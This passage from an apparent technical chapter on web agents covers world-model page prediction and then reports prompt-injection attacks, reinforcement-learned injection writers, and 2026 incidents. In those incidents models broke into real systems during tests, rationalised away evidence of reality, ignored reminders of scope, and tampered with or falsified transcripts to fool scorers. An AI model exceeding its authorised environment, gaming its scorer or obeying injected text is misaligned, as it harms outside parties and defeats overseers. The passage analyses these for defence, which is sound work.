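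$$\big|J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi)\big| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P.$$

Here $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in the predicted reward for any state and action, $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest error in the transition probabilities, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward for a step. The term $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter, and the possible damage from wrong transitions grows with the square of that number.

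The formula guarantees little for web tasks. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and a transition error of 1%, the second term is 1.8, which is more than the highest possible expected reward of 1 in a task with a single final reward. The formula also uses the largest error anywhere on the site, and one invented discount code can make that error very large.

Li and colleagues measured what happens in practice. Agents shopped in a predicted version of WebShop, and the researchers then replayed the same actions in the real one. With their Qwen-based prediction model, the averages over seven agents were:

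| Where the agent chose its actions | Where the purchase counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real WebShop | Real WebShop | 30.2% |
| Predicted WebShop | Predicted WebShop | 21.8% |
| Predicted WebShop | Real WebShop | 20.1% |

Replayed plans succeeded about two-thirds as often as plans made in the real shop, and about three-quarters as often with a Llama-based prediction model.

The last two rows differ by only 1.7 points. This is surprising, since false successes like the one with the discount code would make the predicted rate much higher than the replayed rate. Most of the loss seems to come from agents failing in the predicted shop when they could have succeeded in the real one. But these agents had not trained in the predicted shop, so they had no chance to learn its weaknesses, and the gap could be larger after reinforcement learning.

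Search results caused much of the trouble, because a model can't know which of a million products a query will return. Supplying real search results at the start raised GPT-4o's replayed success rate from 56% of its normal level to nearly 100%. In a text-based household game with fixed rules, the rate was already close to 100% on average without such help.

### Keeping predictions close to the real site

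The most direct remedy is to supply real pages. WebDreamer gets a real page after every action, so it never bases its next prediction on an earlier mistake. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends the same approach for world models generally, predicting only short stretches and replanning often from real feedback.

Another remedy is to discard bad predictions. *Imagine to Act* (Ning, Niu and colleagues, 2026) generates images of phone screens, each based on the previous one, so visual flaws can build up. A second model tries to identify the intended next action on each screen, and the software drops the screen if the model's confidence is too low. This catches blurred or garbled screens, but it would probably keep the cart with the discount code, because the next action there is obvious.

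More varied training data helps a prediction model when the agent using it behaves unlike the ones in the recordings. In a science game, Li and colleagues first trained their prediction model only on GPT-4o's attempts. The weaker GPT-4o-mini then made plans in the predicted game, and these succeeded in the real game at 49% of its normal rate. The figure rose to 81% when the prediction model was trained on the same number of attempts from four different agents. Variety should matter in reinforcement learning too, because the agent's behaviour changes as it trains.

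A language model writes a page token by token, so a wrong product name near the top can affect everything below it. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) instead generate a representation of the whole observation at once, which can remove this source of error. They use the model to estimate a new agent's performance without running the agent on a real site. Errors can still carry over from one page to the next.

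### When prediction is worth the cost

Predicting a page doesn't necessarily take less time or computation than loading it. At 50 tokens per second, a model takes a minute to generate a page of 3,000 tokens, though a server can generate many pages at once. Training the smallest WebWorld model took about four days on 16 A100 processors, and training the largest took nearly 13 days.

For ordinary browsing, real pages are available in large numbers. *BrowserForge* ran up to 300 browsers in parallel and collected 203,238 attempts, each on a different website. Only about 30% of the steps passed its quality checks, but training a small model to imitate a sample of them raised the model's success rate on Online-Mind2Web from 25.7% to 33.3%. However, its tasks excluded logins and payments, where a substitute for real pages would be most useful.

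If a working copy of the site with a database already exists, it is better for reinforcement learning because it rejects an invalid code every time and a checker can read the resulting order. Predicting pages is more attractive when nobody can run the site but recordings of it exist, or when real attempts are so slow that an agent should practice beforehand. DreamGym's results on WebShop support training on predictions first and then on real attempts.

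For the flight task, an agent could learn from predicted pages to open the fare rules and use the refundable filter. It would still need the real site to find out that the cheapest refundable fare is $239. Before pressing "Pay", the agent might notice from a predicted page that the total or date is wrong.

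## Hostile pages and real consequences: prompt injection and the 2026 test incidents

The decision process described so far assumes that websites aren't designed to mislead the agent, that the agent is working where its designers think it is, and that it can't reach the program that scores it. Each of these assumptions has failed in documented cases from 2025 and 2026. Some of these cases come from cybersecurity tests rather than ordinary browsing, but browsing agents depend on the same assumptions and can also take actions that can't be undone.

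### Instructions on a page

Prompt injection is text planted in material a model will process, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the attack "agent hijacking" when the text arrives through outside data such as emails or websites. Suppose the fare rules that the flight agent opens at turn 2 contain a line, added by a dishonest seller, telling AI assistants to choose the most expensive ticket. The line enters the model's context as tokens, just as the traveller's request did. Masking page tokens during training doesn't prevent the attack, because the model still bases its next action on them.

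In the single-turn setting, planted text can enter only through the prompt, for example when a user pastes in an email. Once the model starts writing, nobody can add anything. In a browser, the history $H_t$ gains a new observation at every turn, and a stranger may have written part of it. Suppose that 1% of pages contain an attack and the model follows 3.7% of the attacks it encounters. The chance that at least one succeeds over $T$ pages is

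$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.037)^T,$$

which is 0.26% for seven pages and 3.6% for 100. Even the smaller figure would mean about 2,600 hijacked episodes in a million.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an injection that produces misleading text in a chat can cause irreversible actions when the model has tools. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent's software. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) tested attackers who controlled only the content of web pages. One attack, which traps a team of agents in handing a task back and forth, had no effect on single agents but succeeded 80% of the time on average against teams built on three of the four models tested.

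### An attacker trained by reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections, so that it could look for attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser. For this attacker, an action is a piece of planted text, and the browsing agent is part of the environment. Reward is sparse and late, because a successful attack may have to steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps.

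OpenAI's attacker model can try an attack in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returns the browsing agent's reasoning and actions, which give the attacker much more to learn from than a single pass or fail. OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning, so its attacker has an advantage over outsiders.

In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent to ignore the attacks that work, then looks for more. The company considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people.

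### Why this is a game

In a Markov decision process, the transition function stays the same while the policy changes. A live shop already strains this assumption when it redesigns its pages, but it doesn't choose the new design to defeat the agent. An attacker does. Qi and colleagues note that several interacting agents call for a Markov game, in which each has its own actions and reward. If the attacker's action is $b_t$, the next state follows

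$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, b_t).$$

If the attacker always follows the same policy $\sigma$, averaging over its actions gives an ordinary transition function,

$$P_\sigma(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \sigma(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b),$$

and the problem is an MDP again. But an attacker who learns will change $\sigma$ in response to the agent's policy, so every improvement in the agent can change the problem it faces.

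Testing against a fixed collection of attacks can understate how vulnerable an agent is. Suppose an agent falls for common attacks 1% of the time and for a rare type 40% of the time. On a test with 95% common attacks and 5% rare ones, the attack success rate is about 3%. An attacker who discovers the weakness will use only the rare type and succeed 40% of the time.

OpenAI's own results are similar. OpenAI reports that a later attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against nearly all the models it was tested on, up to and including GPT-5.5. After training on its injections, GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes a test with attacks collected by an outside company, Gray Swan. Given 15 attempts per scenario, these attacks had an estimated 27.0% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-5.6 Sol, and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. On OpenAI's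 internal test, which uses GPT-Red, the share of indirect attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The figures from the two tests aren't directly comparable because the outside test allows more attempts, but the outside test is better evidence of how the models would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

In July 2026, Anthropic published results for attacks on its models in a browser. Professional testers wrote the attacks for 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each, and a program checked whether the injection had worked. These are the results for models that reasoned before acting:

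| Model | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% |

The safeguards check incoming data for injections and separately block dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. The attack success rates of zero are impressive, but with 129 scenarios, the true rate could still be about 2% of scenarios. Resistance in one environment is also weak evidence of resistance in another. In a coding test, only 0.45% of attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded, though that test used a different attacker.

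### Whether the environment is real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked the model to break into a practice computer and retrieve a secret string. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database.

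In the terms of a POMDP, whether the environment is real is a hidden part of the state. The payment page on a copy of a booking site may look exactly like the original, but only the original charges a card. The agent has to infer which one it is using, and Bayes' rule describes how the evidence should add up:

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid o_{1:n})}{P(\text{simulated} \mid o_{1:n})} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(o_i \mid \text{real})}{P(o_i \mid \text{simulated})}.$$

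If an agent starts with a 5% probability that its environment is real, ten independent observations that are each twice as likely in a real environment raise it to 98%.

Mythos 5's stated conclusions didn't follow this pattern. When Anthropic showed each result from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, they judged 79% to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated a result as evidence of a real system only three times, about 1% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the copies didn't see the earlier context, including the instruction that there was no internet access. That instruction was a good reason to doubt one or two signs, but not hundreds. The model explained the signs as parts of a very elaborate simulation. If a simulation can imitate anything, every ratio in the formula is 1 and no observation can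 count against the simulation explanation.

An agent doesn't need to be sure that its environment is real before it should stop. If an action brings a benefit $g$ in either case and does damage $L$ only in a real environment, it is worth taking only when

$$P(\text{real}) < \frac{g}{L}.$$

If the damage would be 100 times the benefit, even a 1% chance of causing it is too high. When Anthropic interrupted the run and asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, the model said 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. Across many such exchanges in which the model admitted some chance of harm, it stopped or scaled back its plans in only 7% and withdrew the admission in 56%.

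Anthropic also reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the software, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs. It refrained from publishing the software on the server only when explicitly told that the server was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

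A reminder to interact only with the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the context. With one turn after the reminder, the rate fell to 55%, and with three, to 40%. These reruns began from a record that already contained the model's earlier behaviour, so the rates might differ in a new episode. Still, the drop suggests a risk for long browsing tasks, where the user's conditions may be dozens of turns old by the time the agent reaches the payment page.

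An agent can recognize that a system is real and still attack it. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorization, so permission is another hidden part of the state that an agent has to infer correctly. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task, which shows why an agent needs a working way to stop.

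Anthropic found reasoning in its training records that was biased toward assuming actions were harmless, but it couldn't identify a single cause. Training in simulated environments is a possible cause, since an agent there loses nothing by making that assumption, but the biased reasoning didn't become more common as training went on. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. However, the newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test can't establish what they would do if they were wrong about that.

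### Agents that investigated their own scoring

In July 2026, OpenAI ran many agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test of the same kind. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

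The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret strings, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any string they hadn't obtained in the intended way. Much of their work was an attempt to get around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented.

The basic decision process treats the reward function as fixed, but in practice a program running on a computer computes the reward. One can write the state as $(x, c)$, where $x$ is the condition of the task and $c$ is the condition of the scorer and the records it uses. An agent that exploits a faulty checker finds an $x$ that the checker wrongly accepts, while an agent that tampers with the scorer changes $c$. Nothing in the objective $J(\pi)$ gives honest work a higher value than either of these.

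Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. Honest work on such a task has an expected reward of 0, so even a 1% chance of fooling the scorer is better. This doesn't fully explain their behaviour, because some agents risked their own success by running experiments to get information for the others. Some of those agents, though, thought they had already been disqualified for seeing the string too early, so they had little to lose.

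The agents also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. This is a danger for training with a judge model, which may reward a false transcript even if it judges what it receives correctly. The transcript has to come from software that the agent can't alter. Attempts also need to be properly isolated from each other. In this case, a shared service for installing software had let the agents find each other.

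METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the transcripts, so the exact numbers may change. OpenAI has since tested whether its models attack a planted target in the scoring system when they face very hard ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't establish how Astra would behave in other settings.

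### Irreversible actions and the user's approval

An action is irreversible if no later action can restore the previous state. Sending an email and deleting a file that has no backup are both irreversible. Paying for a refundable ticket is partly reversible, though the traveller may wait weeks for the refund. A reset undoes any mistake on a copy of a website, but even one mistake on the real site may do too much harm.

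Asking the user for confirmation changes the decision process in two ways. First, it adds the question as an action, and the user's answer tells the agent what the user wants. Like opening the fare rules, asking provides information without changing anything on the website. Second, it makes some actions unavailable until the user approves them. The flight agent would stop at turn 6, show the traveller the flight and the $239 total, and press "Pay" only if the traveller said yes.

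OpenAI's agents receive a confirmation policy as written instructions and learn to follow it in training. The company tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and other traps. The table shows how often they caused unwanted outcomes, in percent.

| Model | Unauthorized transactions, without policy | With policy | All unwanted outcomes, without policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
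| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5 | 5.3 | 19.7 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6 | 4.6 | 13.5 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0 | 7.4 | 18.8 | 8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The policy helped the GPT-5.6 models most. It didn't eliminate unauthorized transactions, because the model still has to recognize when an action needs approval. Software that blocks every unapproved payment would be stricter, but it would also have to detect when a button labelled "Continue" charges the card.

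The comparison doesn't measure what the policy costs users in time and unfinished tasks. A simple calculation shows when asking is worthwhile. If the agent is about to make a mistake with probability $q$, the mistake would cost $L$, and the user would notice it with probability $d$, then a question that costs the user $c$ in time and attention is worth asking when

$$q\,d\,L > c.$$

If there is a 5% chance of a $200 mistake and the user would catch it 80% of the time, asking the user first saves $8 on average. Asking before opening the fare rules would save nothing. Asking too often also lowers $d$, the chance that the user catches a mistake, because people start approving without reading.

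The booking site holds the $239 seat for ten minutes, so the seat may be gone if the agent waits an hour for the traveller's answer. Other precautions limit what the agent can do. OpenAI recommends using Atlas's agent without access to the user's accounts when a task doesn't require a login. In that mode, the flight agent could compare fares but couldn't pay with the stored card. Fortune (2025) also describes a "Watch Mode" that keeps the user involved while the agent works on sensitive sites, which reduces the time the agent saves.

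Reinforcement learning can teach an agent not to ask the user for approval before paying. With a discount of 0.99 per turn, a booking that takes one extra turn for approval earns about 1% less reward than one without it, and when training runs on a copy of the site, an unapproved payment does no harm. A developer could give zero reward for any payment without approval. But the training would also need a simulated user who sometimes refuses, so that the agent can practise responding, and a reward that depends on whether the agent respects the refusal.
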